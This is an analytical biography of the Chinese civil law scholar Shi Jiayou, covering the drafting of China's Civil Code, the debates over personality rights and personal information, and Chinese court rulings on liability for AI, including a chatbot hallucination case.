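# Shi Jiayou: civil lawyer and comparative lawyer at Renmin University of China

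## Legal training in Beijing and Paris, and first works

Shi Jiayou (石佳友) is a professor of civil law at Renmin University of China in Beijing. Shi studied law in China and France, sat on expert committees for drafting China's Civil Code, and has since written on personal information and artificial intelligence.

The Civil Code governs most dealings between private persons in China. The national legislature adopted it on 28 May 2020, and it took effect on 1 January 2021. Its 1,260 articles fall into seven books: general provisions, property, contracts, personality rights (protections of the person, such as rights to name, likeness and privacy), marriage and family, inheritance, and tort (compensation for harm). It is Communist China's first civil code, as Jiang and Sirena note in *The Making of the Chinese Civil Code*, and it came after half a century of attempts.

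### Civil law, codification and comparative law

Civil law is the law between private persons. It determines whether a sale binds the buyer, who inherits a flat, and who pays when a careless driver injures a cyclist. Lawyers call it private law to contrast it with public law, which concerns the state and its powers.

Codification means gathering a whole field of law into one ordered statute, as France did for civil law in 1804. Lawyers in countries that follow this model start from the code's general principles and apply them to the case at hand. A contributor to the Association Henri Capitant's *Les droits de tradition civiliste en question* argues that this makes law easier to find and its results easier to predict. The association promotes French legal culture, and another part of the same work lists the French tradition's strengths in response to the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports.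 The argument is therefore advocacy, but it does explain why a country might want a code.

Wang Liming (2008), also a professor at Renmin, set out three options in *中国民事立法体系化之路径* ("The path to systematising China's civil legislation"). The legislature could keep separate statutes on subjects such as contracts and property, combine the existing statutes in a compilation, or write a code. Wang thought separate statutes would diverge in their basic values and a compilation would put laws side by side without making them consistent, which left a code. Wang added that lawmakers would still have to coordinate the code with any remaining separate statutes. According to Wang, most Chinese scholars favoured codification by then, but the other two options still had some influence.

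Shi trained for work in comparative law, the study of how different legal systems handle the same legal question. Lawmakers often draw on it when they write new rules, and a country drafting a code can use people who know how older codes have fared.

### Degrees and the Paris thesis

An undated *Curriculum Vitae* hosted by the University of Macau gives the fullest account of Shi's education. Shi earned a bachelor's degree in law from Renmin in 1996, a Chinese lawyer's certificate in 1997 and a master's in civil and commercial law from Renmin in 2000. That year Shi also joined "Law in Europe", an exchange programme with the University of Paris I (Panthéon-Sorbonne). Shi received a doctorate in comparative law from Paris I in 2005, with the highest distinction and a subsidy for publishing the dissertation, and a second doctorate, in civil and commercial law, from Renmin in 2006.

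Chinese jurists had studied in France before Shi. Zhu (2021) writes in *La place de l'enseignement du droit français dans la modernisation chinoise* that French civil law mattered to China's modernisation largely because many of the people involved had studied in French law schools. But the drafters of the civil code that the Nationalist government enacted in 1929 modelled it on the German code. The Communist government abolished the 1929 code in 1949, though it remains in use in Taiwan. Nationalisation and central planning then left little role for private law until the economic reforms of the late 1970s.

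Chinese civil law afterwards developed piecemeal. Jiang and Sirena describe a framework statute of 1986, the General Principles of Civil Law, which covered property, contract, tort and unjust enrichment in only 156 articles. After several failed attempts to write a full code, the legislature began enacting the parts one at a time, starting with a contract statute in 1999. A draft code reached the National People's Congress on 24 December 2002. Piquet (2005), in *Un code à décoder*, placed the draft in a longer series of reforms that had relied heavily on legal transplants (rules borrowed from abroad), and asked what codification could mean in China.

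Shi's thesis dates from that period. The French law publisher LGDJ published it in 2006 as *La codification du droit civil chinois au regard de l'expérience française* (roughly, "Codifying Chinese civil law in light of the French experience"). As its title indicates, the thesis is about what China could learn, in writing a civil code, from the country with the best-known one. France had experience in revising codes as well as writing them. After adopting its civil code in 1804, it thoroughly revised several of its other codes and updated parts of the civil code in the second half of the twentieth century. It could therefore offer lessons in keeping a code up to date as well as in writing one.

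The book has 451 pages, including a forty-page bibliography, and is volume 473 of LGDJ's private law series. Mireille Delmas-Marty, a leading French scholar of comparative law, wrote the preface. Neither the library record nor the CV summarises the argument, so we can only guess which French solutions Shi recommended and which Shi thought unsuited to China. The distinction, the subsidy and the preface are good evidence that French academics thought well of the work, but no evidence that Chinese lawmakers used it.

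### How much to leave to the judge

Law Press in Beijing published Shi's second book, *The Methodology of the Civil Codification*, in 2007. Its title shifts the focus from the French example to the general problem of how to build a code. Shi's own views from this period are clearest in *民法典与法官裁量权* ("Civil Code and Discretionary Power of Judges"), an article published in a Renmin law journal in December 2007.

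The article is about general clauses, which set a broad standard, such as a duty to act in good faith, and leave the courts to apply it. Shi argued that general clauses and judicial discretion depend on each other. A general clause can fill gaps in a code, correct harsh results and generate new rules, but only if judges are free to use it that way. Every code contains omissions and even mistakes, and Shi thought judicial interpretation was the most effective remedy.

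Drafters who try to constrain judges with very detailed articles therefore harm the code, which adapts less well and ages faster. Shi regarded the old dispute over whether judges may make law as settled, but worried that legislation was filling up with technical detail that crowded out interpretation. Shi concluded that the future Chinese code should leave judges ample room.

People usually defend codes on the ground that anyone can read them and learn their legal position, but readers learn less from a broad clause than from a detailed one. A litigant may have to wait years for the courts to settle what the clause covers. Whether a broad clause is worth this uncertainty depends a good deal on how consistently the courts decide, and the fault rule in the code that China eventually adopted is a fair test.

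### An illustration: fault in the French and Chinese codes

The following comparison is an illustration and does not come from Shi's writings. It concerns fault liability, the rule that a person who causes harm must pay compensation only if they were at fault, for example by being careless.

Article 1240 of the French code (Article 1382 until a renumbering in 2016) requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another to compensate for it. Article 1165 of the Chinese code makes a person liable for infringing the "civil rights and interests of others" through fault and causing damage. Both articles require fault, damage and a causal link between them, but under the Chinese article the victim must also identify a right or interest that the other party infringed.

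Suppose a builder carelessly cuts an electricity company's power cable, and a factory has to stop for a day. Nothing in the factory breaks and nobody gets hurt, but the owner loses a day's earnings. Lawyers call this pure economic loss.

Under the French article the owner has a claim in principle, because lost earnings are damage. The owner must still prove the loss. In a 1987 case that Jiang and Sirena cite, France's highest civil court accepted that pure economic loss is recoverable but refused compensation because the damage was too uncertain. By contrast, Germany's main tort provision lists the protected rights, and the German courts have concluded that it does not cover pure economic loss.

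In China the answer is unclear. The Tort Liability Law of 2009, which the Civil Code replaced, had one article that resembled the German list and another that resembled the French rule, and the courts reached inconsistent results. Jiang and Sirena think the wording of Article 1165 shows that the French view prevailed among the drafters. But they also report that nobody debated the change before the code passed, and that two people who worked on the drafting disagree about it. Zhou Youjun holds that the law has not changed and that "civil interests" are the ones on the old list. Meng Qiang, secretary of the drafting committee, reads the phrase broadly and expects protection for pure economic loss to grow. The evidence for these positions, a WeChat article and an email from June 2020, is thin support for any theory of what the legislature meant.

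So two articles that look much alike may produce different results for the factory owner. The standard explanation among comparative lawyers is that the law is made up of separate components, such as the text of the statute, the decisions of judges and the writings of scholars, and that these can differ from one another. The Italian scholar Rodolfo Sacco calls them "formants". Following Sacco, the textbook *Droit comparé* calls it a simplification to speak of "the rule" of a legal system in the singular.

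Under Article 1186 of the Chinese code, the two sides may share the loss "according to the law" when neither was at fault. Jiang and Sirena know of no Western counterpart to this "liability in equity". Someone who compared only the two fault rules would miss it and think the systems more alike than they are.

The phrase "civil rights and interests" is open enough for courts to extend protection to new kinds of loss without waiting for the legislature, which is the benefit Shi had in mind in his 2007 argument. But until courts do so consistently, the factory owner cannot know whether a lawsuit is worth bringing.

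### Writing on Europe and translating EU law

Shi's early publications also went well beyond private law. The Macau CV lists two articles in the *Journal of European Studies* of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. The 2004 article used that year's French regional elections to examine France's constitutional system. The 2005 article discussed "post-modern Europe" and what it implied for China. A 2006 article on the bicentenary of the French Civil Code returned to the subject of the thesis.

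In 2007 two of Shi's translations from French appeared in Macao. One was Joël Rideau's textbook on the institutional law of the European Union and the European Communities, which covers such matters as which body may legislate. The other was *L'ordre juridique de l'Union européenne* by Jean-Victor Louis and Thierry Ronse, on the Union's legal order, the system that makes EU rules binding on member states and their courts. Both books deal with public law rather than private law subjects such as contracts and inheritance. Shi had to settle on a Chinese term for every European concept, so the work must have made Shi closely familiar with how EU legislation works. The CV lists EU law as a research field, alongside comparative law and international commercial law.

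### Posts at Renmin and abroad

By the end of 2007 Shi was an associate professor at Renmin's law school, according to the author note to the article on judges. According to the CV, whose latest publications are also from 2007, Shi was also assistant dean and was responsible for the school's cooperation with Europe. Shi also chaired the Chinese section of the Association Henri Capitant, presided over a Forum of Francophone Jurists in China and sat on the council of the national association for European law.

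Shi later became director of Renmin's Center for Research on Legal Systems in French-speaking Countries, according to an undated University of Geneva profile, *Professor SHI Jiayou*. The profile also lists Shi as executive director of a national research centre for civil and commercial law and as the author of four books and about forty articles.

Shi has held visiting posts in several countries, at universities with links to the French language. The CV lists Paris II, Montpellier I and the University of Can Tho in Vietnam. The Geneva profile also lists Paris II, along with Paris VIII, Perpignan, Toulouse and two Canadian universities, Ottawa and Laurentian, and describes Shi as a visiting professor and co-supervisor there. An undated author note at the Dutch bookseller Donner adds Geneva. None of the three sources gives dates or lengths of stay, and a visiting title can mean a week of lectures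 or a full semester.

Shi was probably promoted to full professor between 2016 and 2024. The Geneva profile still lists Shi as "associate professor", and it must date from 2016 or later because it mentions Shi's place on drafting committees formed that year. The Donner note uses "professor", as does *Le Code civil chinois* (2024), the Association Henri Capitant's programme for a Paris conference on 10 October 2024. University profiles often go out of date, so the promotion could have come a little before 2016.

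## Work on China's Civil Code, 2016 to 2020

In 2016, ten years after Shi's Paris thesis on codification came out as a book, Shi got a chance to work on a civil code. China had tried and failed to write one four times since 1949.

Zhang Xianchu (2016), in *The New Round of Civil Law Codification in China*, attributes the failure of the early attempts at a code mostly to politics. The attempts of 1954–56 and 1962–64 produced drafts modelled on the Soviet civil code of 1922, but a planned economy had little room for private rights, and political campaigns cut both short. A third attempt began in the late 1970s and produced drafts of more than 460 articles before the legislature dissolved the drafting group in 1981. Peng Zhen, one of its vice-chairmen, explained that economic reform had left too many questions open. The fourth attempt started in 1998. Crea and Diliberto, in *The Chinese Civil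 Code and 'Fascination' with Roman Law*, recount that a Chinese professor took a questionnaire to Italian scholars that asked, among other things, whether the German structure for a code was still modern. Chen (2022), in *Continuity and change*, writes that the legislature set aside the idea of a single code in 2004.

The Communist Party ordered the fifth attempt at a civil code in 2014, and the legislature planned it in two steps, according to NPC Observer's *2020 NPC Session* (2020). The National People's Congress first passed the General Provisions, the rules common to all of civil law, on 15 March 2017. Its Standing Committee received the other six books in August 2018, then split them up and reviewed them at five more sessions from December 2018 to October 2019. Every book had two readings. Personality rights, marriage and family, and tort had a third, according to the official progress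 report that Shen Chunyao delivered in December 2019. That month the drafters joined the General Provisions to the other six books, and the full Congress passed the complete code in May 2020.

Chen argues that political backing of this kind gets a code finished but may also rush it. One of Chen's examples is Article 153, which voids a contract that breaks a mandatory rule unless the rule is one that does not make contracts void. Without a test to distinguish the two kinds of rule, the article is circular. Chen also worries that codes "fossilize", since amending one takes longer and costs more than amending a single statute. Shi's 2007 article offered an answer to both problems, which was to let judges repair the code.

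### Shi's seat on the expert committees

According to the University of Geneva profile, Shi belonged to the expert committees that the China Law Society, the official national association of lawyers and legal scholars, set up in 2016 to draft the Code's new sections on contract law and personality rights.

According to Shen's explanation of the August 2018 draft, the society was one of five bodies that worked on the text with the Legislative Affairs Commission, the legislature's own legal staff. The others were the supreme court, the chief prosecutor's office, the Ministry of Justice and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The society therefore gave Shi a formal channel to the people who wrote the Code, but it was one of several, and the participants did not all want the same thing. Liang Huixing, the best-known opponent of a separate book on personality rights, worked at the Academy.

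Membership is therefore weak evidence of influence, and the profile does not link Shi to any particular article of the Code. Better evidence would be a committee draft under Shi's name whose wording reappeared in the Code, or a drafter's statement that Shi proposed a particular change.

Contract law also left less to influence than the size of the contract book suggests. The book has 526 articles, over 40 per cent of the Code, but Chen finds that most of its rules carry over from earlier contract law. Chen picks out two notable changes. First, the drafters declined to write a general part on all obligations, which the German and Dutch codes have, and put matters such as unjust enrichment at the end of the contract book. Second, the Code gives a party who has broken a contract a new way out of it.

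Suppose a shopkeeper's business fails two years into a ten-year lease, and the landlord refuses to end the lease or find another tenant. Ordinarily only the innocent party may end a contract over a breach, so the shopkeeper remains bound by a lease that no longer serves any purpose. As Chen describes it, the reform lets the defaulting party ask a court to end the contract when the breach was not wilful and continuing would be plainly unfair. Article 580 of the adopted Code instead lets either party ask a court to end the contract if performance is, for example, impossible or too expensive to enforce, and the contract can no longer achieve its purpose. The party in breach still owes compensation.

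Critics feared that people would abandon bad bargains, and Chen thinks the rule may upset a settled balance between the parties. Compensation is still owed, which removes much of that danger, though a landlord may still find the loss hard to prove. Shi served on the contract committee, but we can't infer from that which side Shi took.

### Whether personality rights needed their own book

A 2002 draft of China's civil code included a separate book on personality rights, which the French and German codes do not have, and scholars argued about it for most of the next two decades. Shen Yunqiao points out in *质疑人格权法定* ("Questioning the statutory fixing of personality rights") that both sides thought the rights important. They disagreed about where such rights come from and where they belong in a code.

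Wang Liming, Shi's colleague at Renmin, was the leading advocate. In *人格权制度在中国民法典中的地位* ("The place of personality rights in China's civil code", 2003), Wang listed three objections and conceded that each had some merit.

The first was that China belongs to the Roman-law tradition, and the German code, the usual model, gives personality rights no separate place. Wang replied that these rights developed mostly in the twentieth century, especially after the Second World War. The French code dates from 1804 and the German from 1896, so what they omit is little guide to what a new code should contain. This seems right, but it doesn't show that a new code needs a separate book on personality rights. German courts developed strong protection for personality after the war without one, so a country can modernise this part of its law without changing the structure of its code.

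Opponents also held that personality rights cannot be separated from personality, meaning a human being's standing as a person in law. The rules on who counts as a person come at the front of a code, and they argued that the rights belong there too. Wang thought this confused the rights with legal standing. A man whose neighbour ruins his reputation has lost something he was entitled to, but he keeps his legal standing and can still own a house and sign contracts. Peng Chengxin and Li Dongyu (2025), in *人格权法自主知识创新的理论基础与制度表达* ("Theoretical basis and institutional expression of innovation in personality rights law"), still base the case for the separate book on this distinction.

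Yin Tian (2003), in *论人格权的本质* ("On the nature of personality rights"), took the same objection further. Yin argued that personality is a status conferred by the constitution, so people have personality rights before any civil code grants them. On this view, treating them as ordinary private rights, alongside property and contract claims, would demean them, and companies have no personality rights because they merely imitate persons to do business. Yin may be right about the origin of the rights, but a civil code can spell out rights it did not create. Victims still need such rules to sue a neighbour or a newspaper, because Chinese courts do not base civil judgments on the constitution.

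The third objection on Wang's list was that personality rights matter only once somebody infringes them, so tort law can deal with them. Suppose a gym puts a member's photograph on a billboard without asking. The member can sue for compensation under tort law, and opponents thought that was enough. But a member may also want to sell the gym permission to use the picture, or to stop the billboard before it goes up. Neither fits easily into tort law, which is about compensating for harm already done. In *《民法典人格权编(草案)》的贡献与使命* ("The contribution and mission of the draft personality rights book"), Fang Shaokun and Cao Xiangjian (2019) therefore saw the draft's main achievement as stating the rights positively, so that people know their limits in advance.

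The adopted Code does cover the gym member's other two wishes. Article 993 allows people to license the use of their name or likeness, and Article 997 allows a court to order someone to stop an infringement that is under way or about to happen. Peng and Li count such injunctions among the book's innovations, along with rules that adjust damages to the circumstances. They cite these examples to argue that the book changed the substance of the law as well as its arrangement.

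An opponent could accept all this and still ask why the new rules needed their own book, since the legislature could have put licensing and injunctions in the General Provisions or the tort book. Separating the rights from the remedies also has drawbacks, because a lawyer with a defamation case now has to read two books together. Jiang (2021) lists the practical effects of having personality rights outside tort law among the sources of confusion about the new Code. Wang's replies establish that China needed fuller rules on personality rights, but they are less convincing on the need for a separate book, which was the point in dispute.

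Some advocates of the book wanted statute to fix the types of personality right. Shen Yunqiao objected that such rights are open-ended and that Chinese courts had protected interests that no statute listed, and proposed that courts keep recognising new rights alongside the legislature. The final text largely met this objection. Article 990, as translated in China Justice Observer's *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020), lists rights from life to privacy, ends the list with "and the like", and adds other interests arising from personal liberty and human dignity. That addition is a general clause of the sort Shi had defended in 2007. The list also includes the right to a trade name, so the legislature evidently did not accept Yin's view that businesses have no such rights.

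### How the supporters won

Scholars' arguments probably did not settle the matter. Yang Lixin and Hu Yan (2016) published a complete model law on personality rights, with reasons for each article, and claimed that a growing majority of civil lawyers favoured such a law. Yang, also a Renmin professor, was hardly neutral. Even if there was a majority, it did not get its way at once.

The magazine 新民周刊 (*Xinmin Weekly*, 2020) reports that there was a heated argument at the legislature's offices in September 2015 and that no decision came for years afterwards. An official explanation of the plan for the Code listed several books but not one on personality rights. Liang took the omission as a rejection. Supporters pointed out that the list ended in "etc.", which they thought meant that such a book could still be added.

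In 2017 the supreme court and the chief prosecutor's office supported a separate book on personality rights at a meeting on a scholars' draft. The report to that year's Communist Party congress then listed personality rights separately from other personal rights and from property rights. Fang and Cao recall that many people were surprised when the book appeared in the August 2018 draft, because the two-step plan had not seemed to leave room for it. This order of events fits Chen's view that political will did most to determine the Code's timing and style, and it makes it hard to credit the result to any one academic, even Wang.

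Meng Qinguo (2019), in *论人格权的伦理价值* ("On the ethical value of personality rights"), reports that opponents then attacked the draft almost article by article. Meng found some of this prejudiced and emotional but thought many of the criticisms deserved an answer. Meng considered the personality rights book the Code's only truly Chinese creation but judged the drafting rough, with unclear aims and vague logic in places.

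### Where Shi stood

Shi supported the separate book, calling it a major development and innovation in remarks to the state broadcaster CGTN. Shi expected it to deepen the protection of personal dignity and individual rights. Zhang Yangfei (2020) reported the remarks in *Draft civil code emphasizes personality rights*, a *China Daily* article from the week the Congress met to vote.

Shi had doubts about the first stage of the work, though one would not expect to find them in interviews with state media on the eve of a vote. A chapter by Shi in a later English collection from Routledge is about how human rights relate to personality rights, and its title mentions "deficiencies" in the General Provisions of 2017. So Shi thought their treatment of personality rights fell short, and addressed the same overlap between constitutional and private rights that had led Yin to oppose a separate book.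 The title does not show how Shi answered Yin or which provisions Shi found inadequate.

Shi also wrote about Article 10 of the General Provisions, using it as the example in a 2017 paper on the sources of law. Under Article 10, courts are to apply custom where no statute covers the matter, as long as the custom does not offend public order and good morals. The paper continues Shi's earlier interest in what judges should do when a code does not cover a case.

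### The definition of privacy, from draft to Code

Shi also commented on the chapter on privacy and personal information. Its definition of privacy changed during drafting. The August 2019 draft, prepared for third reading, defined privacy as the private space, activities and information that a person does not want others to know about. It prohibited infringement by spying, intrusion, leaks or public disclosure. WilmerHale's *China's Draft Civil Code to Extend Privacy Protection* (2019) notes that the draft Code was the first to give privacy a statutory definition.

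By May 2020 the definition also included private life, and Article 1032 of the adopted Code protects a natural person's undisturbed private life alongside the three original items. A salesman who phones someone every evening learns no secret and publishes nothing, so his calls are hard to treat as a breach of privacy under the 2019 definition alone. Under Article 1032 they are a breach because they disturb the person's private life.

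In the CGTN remarks, Shi welcomed the chapter, saying that protecting privacy in an information society is "a challenge for the whole world" and that Chinese legislators were offering a Chinese way of meeting it. Shi was praising a finished draft and proposed no wording. The definition already included private life by then, so the remarks give no reason to credit Shi with adding it.

### The English collection on personality rights

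Wang and Shi are credited on a two-volume English work about the new law. *Chinese Law of Personality Rights I: Theory and Practice* is a 256-page collection of essays. The French bookseller Lavoisier lists two publication dates for it, July 2022 and January 2024. AbeBooks describes the second volume, on the experience of codification, as a collection of articles.

In Routledge's contents list, chapters 2 to 8 of the set are by four people, so it would be a mistake to cite the set as a treatise by Wang and Shi. Yang Lixin wrote three of these chapters, Zhang Xinbao two, and Wang and Shi one each. Shi's chapter is on human rights. In one of his chapters, Yang replies to people who wanted no personality rights law in the Code. Wang, Yang and Shi all taught at Renmin and all backed the separate book, so a foreign reader gets the winning side's account and will need to look elsewhere for the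 opponents' best arguments.

Wang also made the case to foreign readers in a journal article. *Personality Rights in China's New Civil Code* (Wang and Xiong, 2020) presents the Code's book on personality rights as a response to new technology and to ordinary people's growing awareness of their rights. This plausibly explains why the public might want such a law. It does not settle the old question of where the law should go, because people who need a remedy, such as victims of a data leak, are unlikely to care which book of the Code contains it.

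### Property after the Code

Shi wrote about the Code's protection of property as well as personality rights. In 2021, Shi and Gao Limei argued in *《民法典》对产权保护的完善与发展* ("Improvement and development of the protection of property rights in the Civil Code") that the Code had improved the rules on establishing, transferring, sharing and using property, and on remedies for its loss. They defined "property" broadly to include company shares and intellectual property as well as land and goods.

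Their guiding principle was fairness between generations and between places, as well as between the parties to a dispute. That is a demanding standard for private law, which mostly settles disputes between living people who are before the court. They also named areas that still needed work with the Code as the centre, including business assets, the property people depend on for their livelihood, natural resources and digital property.

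## From personal information law to artificial intelligence

Shi's documented writing comes closest to artificial intelligence in the 2021 article, which mentions digital property. There is no confirmed text by Shi on AI or on the Personal Information Protection Law, China's data protection statute. Shi may well have written on both, and we can't rule this out from the Macau CV, which stops in 2007, years before the statute existed. We don't know whether or when Shi first wrote on AI, or what liability rule Shi would favour. There is also no documented view from Shi on the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets duties by level of risk, although one would be interesting given Shi's background in EU law.

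The debate around Shi is much better documented, and several participants were his colleagues at Renmin. It started with personal information and moved on to AI. In both areas, much depends on who has to prove what when something goes wrong.

### How the two statutes fit together

The Civil Code covers personal information and privacy in the same chapter of its book on personality rights. Cheng Xiao (2020), a professor at Tsinghua University, explains in *我国《民法典》个人信息保护制度的创新与发展* ("Innovation and development of personal information protection in China's Civil Code") that the Code treats personal information as an interest attached to the person and distinguishes private information from other personal information. For example, the privacy rules apply first to a diagnosis that a patient keeps secret, while normally only the personal information rules apply to a phone number on a business card.

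The legislature adopted the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. In the slides *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用* ("Highlights and application of the Personal Information Protection Law"), Wang Liming points out that the law reaches further than the Code. The Code covers information that can identify a person. The law also covers information that relates to someone already identified or identifiable, such as a shop's record of what a known customer looked at. It binds state bodies as well as companies, and public authorities are responsible for enforcing it.

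Wang regards the statute's private-law rules as special law and the Code as general law, so a judge applies the specific rule where there is one and otherwise falls back on the Code. For example, under Article 69 of the statute, a processor whose unlawful processing of personal information causes damage must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault, whereas under the Code's ordinary fault rule the victim has to prove fault.

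Wang and Ding Xiaodong (2021) call the Code the statute's foundation in *论《个人信息保护法》的亮点、特色与适用* ("On the highlights, characteristics and application of the Personal Information Protection Law"). Wang Qinghua (2022), of Beijing Normal University, disagrees, arguing in *个人信息权的体系化解释* ("A systematic interpretation of the right to personal information") that the statute is public law and that its rights to consult, copy, correct, delete and transfer one's information are a new kind of public-law right, backed by the state's own duty to protect people.

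### Private right or public regulation

In *个人信息保护的法律定位* ("The legal positioning of personal information protection"), Zhou Hanhua (2020), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in detail for public regulation. The Code was then a nearly finished draft.

Zhou thought the drafters had never decided what they were protecting. The first draft of the General Provisions, in June 2016, did not mention personal information. That August, a school-leaver named Xu Yuyu died after phone fraudsters used leaked data to cheat her out of her tuition money. The second draft, in November, included an article on personal information. The final version, Article 111, protects personal information without calling it a right, yet it sits in the chapter on civil rights. Scholars disagreed about what this meant. Zhou noted that Wang Liming had argued for reading a right into the article,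 while a commentary that Wang edited said the legislature had not created one.

According to Zhou, this confusion was bound to happen because the drafters had forced two different systems together. A privacy right binds everyone, so neighbours and newspapers alike must leave a person's secrets alone. But people learn things about each other all the time. If the law is read literally, a guest who tells a friend that somebody at a party was boastful has obtained and passed on personal information, and nobody wants the law to require consent for that. Data protection laws abroad therefore bind mainly organisations that process information systematically, such as the operator of a surveillance camera, rather than passers-by who look at a woman in the street.

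Zhou's other main argument was that victims have trouble proving their claims. If an app sells the phone numbers of a million users and each then gets a few more nuisance calls, a user who sues for compensation has to show actual harm and trace it to this app. Hardly anyone will bother. A regulator can punish the sale itself, whether or not anyone lost money. Zhou added that damages come too late to prevent a leak and that civil liability does little to restrain government bodies.

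Zhou would have preferred the legislature to pass the data statute first and leave the Code to deal with compensation. As it was too late for that, Zhou proposed treating the Code as the older, general law and the data statute as the newer, special one, so that courts would turn to the statute first. Wang Liming would also have courts start there, so their positions are close in practice. They disagree about the nature of the statute, which matters most where it has a gap. Wang would fill the gap from the law of personality rights, but Zhou thought that concepts from that law did not fit the subject.

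Zhou thought it illogical for the draft to treat collecting information and processing it as separate acts, because collecting is where processing starts. The adopted Code uses "processing" for both, as Cheng records, though nothing shows that Zhou's article was the reason. Zhou also preferred "controller" to "processor" as the name for the organisation in charge, but the 2021 statute uses "processor".

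The argument about proof seems to me the strongest part of Zhou's case. It supports having a regulator but doesn't show that private law should not apply, and Zhou accepted that people who suffer real damage should be able to sue. Article 69 has since removed part of the difficulty of proof by making the processor disprove fault, although the user with the nuisance calls must still show damage.

Zhu Zhen (2022), a legal theorist at Jilin University, defends individual rights on a different ground in *捍卫权利模式* ("Defending the rights model"). Zhu argues that if the law only obliges the state to see that information is protected, nobody owes that duty to the person concerned, who then has no standing to demand anything. Zhu thinks dignity requires that people be able to make such demands. But Zhu also accepts that a data statute should consist mostly of duties and prohibitions, so the two camps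 differ less than their labels suggest.

Mei Xiaying (2022) warns in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护* ("Social risk control or protection of individual interests") that a focus on individual interests can hide the statute's public purpose. Mei wants controls matched to the size of the risk. This would help with a problem that Zhou admitted in any system built on individual control: people nearly always click "agree" on consent forms.

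### What can be said of Shi's position

Renmin's law school had no single view, so Shi's post there does not show what Shi thought. Ding Xiaodong, who later wrote with Wang Liming, had argued in a 2018 article, *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路* ("The predicament of private-law protection of personal information and the way out"), that private law often struggles to protect people's information. Ding wanted to revive private law along the lines of consumer protection and to add public regulation of risk.

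The only direct evidence is Shi's praise for the Code's privacy chapter in the May 2020 remarks to CGTN. Zhou had just recommended deleting as many of the draft's substantive rules on personal information as possible. So Shi agreed with Wang that the Code should contain such rules. Shi did not discuss regulators in the remarks, and a person can support the chapter and also want a strong regulator.

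### Wang Liming's questions about AI in 2018

Renmin's civil lawyers were already writing about AI while the Code was in draft. In *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* ("New challenges to civil law scholarship in the age of artificial intelligence"), Wang Liming (2018) asked the drafters to respond to AI so that China would have a code for the twenty-first century.

Wang first considered whether a robot could have legal personality. Saudi Arabia had announced citizenship for a robot, Sophia, in 2017, and some Chinese scholars favoured limited legal personality for AI. Wang opposed the idea for the time being, arguing that robots followed their algorithms and could not hold rights or bear duties independently, and that existing law could make their creators or managers pay for any harm. Wang did not rule out a different answer if machines came to think as well as people do.

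Wang's worries about personality rights were more practical. A drone can film through a bedroom window, and the victim may never learn who was flying it. Software can copy a person's face, voice and gestures. The Code covers some of these problems. Article 1019 forbids using information technology to forge someone's likeness, and Article 1023 extends the protection of likeness, with the necessary adjustments, to the voice.

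Data was a harder problem. AI developers take information from individuals, companies and public bodies and turn it into something new, and Wang saw that both the developers and the people described had a claim to protection. Chinese property law divided things into movables and immovables, and data was neither. Wang identified the problem but did not propose a rule to solve it.

Liability is the least settled part of Wang's article. The article describes a robot that crushed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015 and an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Wang thought that a robot's maker should not automatically pay, because the fault might lie in the program, and that the program's creator should be liable instead. But several firms may have written the program together, and the victim may be unable to tell which one made the mistake. For driverless cars, Wang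 suggested compulsory insurance and left the division of liability for further study.

This is more a list of problems than a scheme for solving them, and it would have been hard to codify. The Code's tort book has no separate rule for AI, so courts have had to apply the general rules.

### The chatbot that offered compensation

In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court issued the first Chinese ruling on a chatbot's false answers. According to *AI“承诺”生成内容有误将赔偿* (2026) ("AI 'promises' compensation if its content is wrong"), a newspaper report, a user named Liang asked an AI app about university admissions on 29 June 2025, and the answer included false information about a campus. When Liang objected, the app repeated that the campus existed and produced an offer of 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. After Liang pasted in the university's own admissions page, the app generated a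 reply that acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

Seagull Song and Wang Mo (2026), of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, set out the court's reasoning in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*. They relied on the court's summary because the judgment was not yet public. The court held that the offer bound nobody. An AI system is not a legal person and so cannot make a promise, as Wang had argued in 2018. The app was also not acting as the company's agent or messenger, and the company had not programmed it to make such offers. The court also thought that a user could not reasonably rely on such text as a commitment.

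The remaining issue was compensation for the false information. The court had to choose between fault liability and product liability, under which a producer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if the producer was not careless. It chose fault liability, reasoning that a chatbot is a service and has no fixed quality to check against a standard. It added that liability without fault would burden providers too heavily and hold back innovation.

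The court found that the company was not at fault. A provider must strictly screen out illegal content, but it need not guarantee that every answer is true, because the technology could not ensure this. It must also warn users clearly that answers may be wrong and use the safeguards normal in the industry, and the company had done both. The court expected more from services in areas such as medicine and psychological counselling, and said that the standard of care should change as the technology develops. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

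The case is a rather weak test of the liability rule. The court stressed that Liang had suffered no actual harm, and product liability also requires harm, so Liang would probably have lost either way. The distinction between services and products would matter much more to someone who took a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice. The case also has little bearing on the machines in Wang's article, since a factory robot or a car is plainly a product, whatever software runs it.

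The ruling illustrates what Shi wanted from judges in 2007. The legislature had written a broad fault clause without chatbots in mind, and a court worked out what care meant for the new technology. There is no record of Shi commenting on the case. Shi could approve of the method without agreeing with the result, since a judge with the same freedom could have set a higher standard of care.

### Fault liability as the national default

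The Supreme People's Court made the same choice for the whole country on 7 September 2026, in 24 provisions on disputes involving AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that these opinions are a statement of judicial policy. They create no new law, but they carry great weight with the lower courts, which had sometimes reached different results.

Under the opinions, a person harmed by AI must prove fault under Article 1165 of the Code unless another law provides otherwise. Judges are to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it carried, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how far they could foresee and control it. The court reasoned that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young. This argument will weaken as the industry matures, and accepting it means that the people harmed bear part of the cost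 of the industry's development.

Because of the exception for other laws, Article 69 of the data statute should still apply when an AI company's unlawful processing of personal information causes damage, and the company would have to disprove fault. A person harmed by false medical advice would have to prove fault unless another special rule applied. Yet in both cases the company holds nearly all the evidence about how its system works.

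This is the most serious objection to the fault rule, and Zhou raised much the same one about private claims in 2020. The Supreme People's Court partly addressed it in copyright cases, where judges may require a developer who denies infringement to produce evidence about its training data and how the model operates. Zhao describes no similar rule for personal injury, where claimants seem to need it at least as much.

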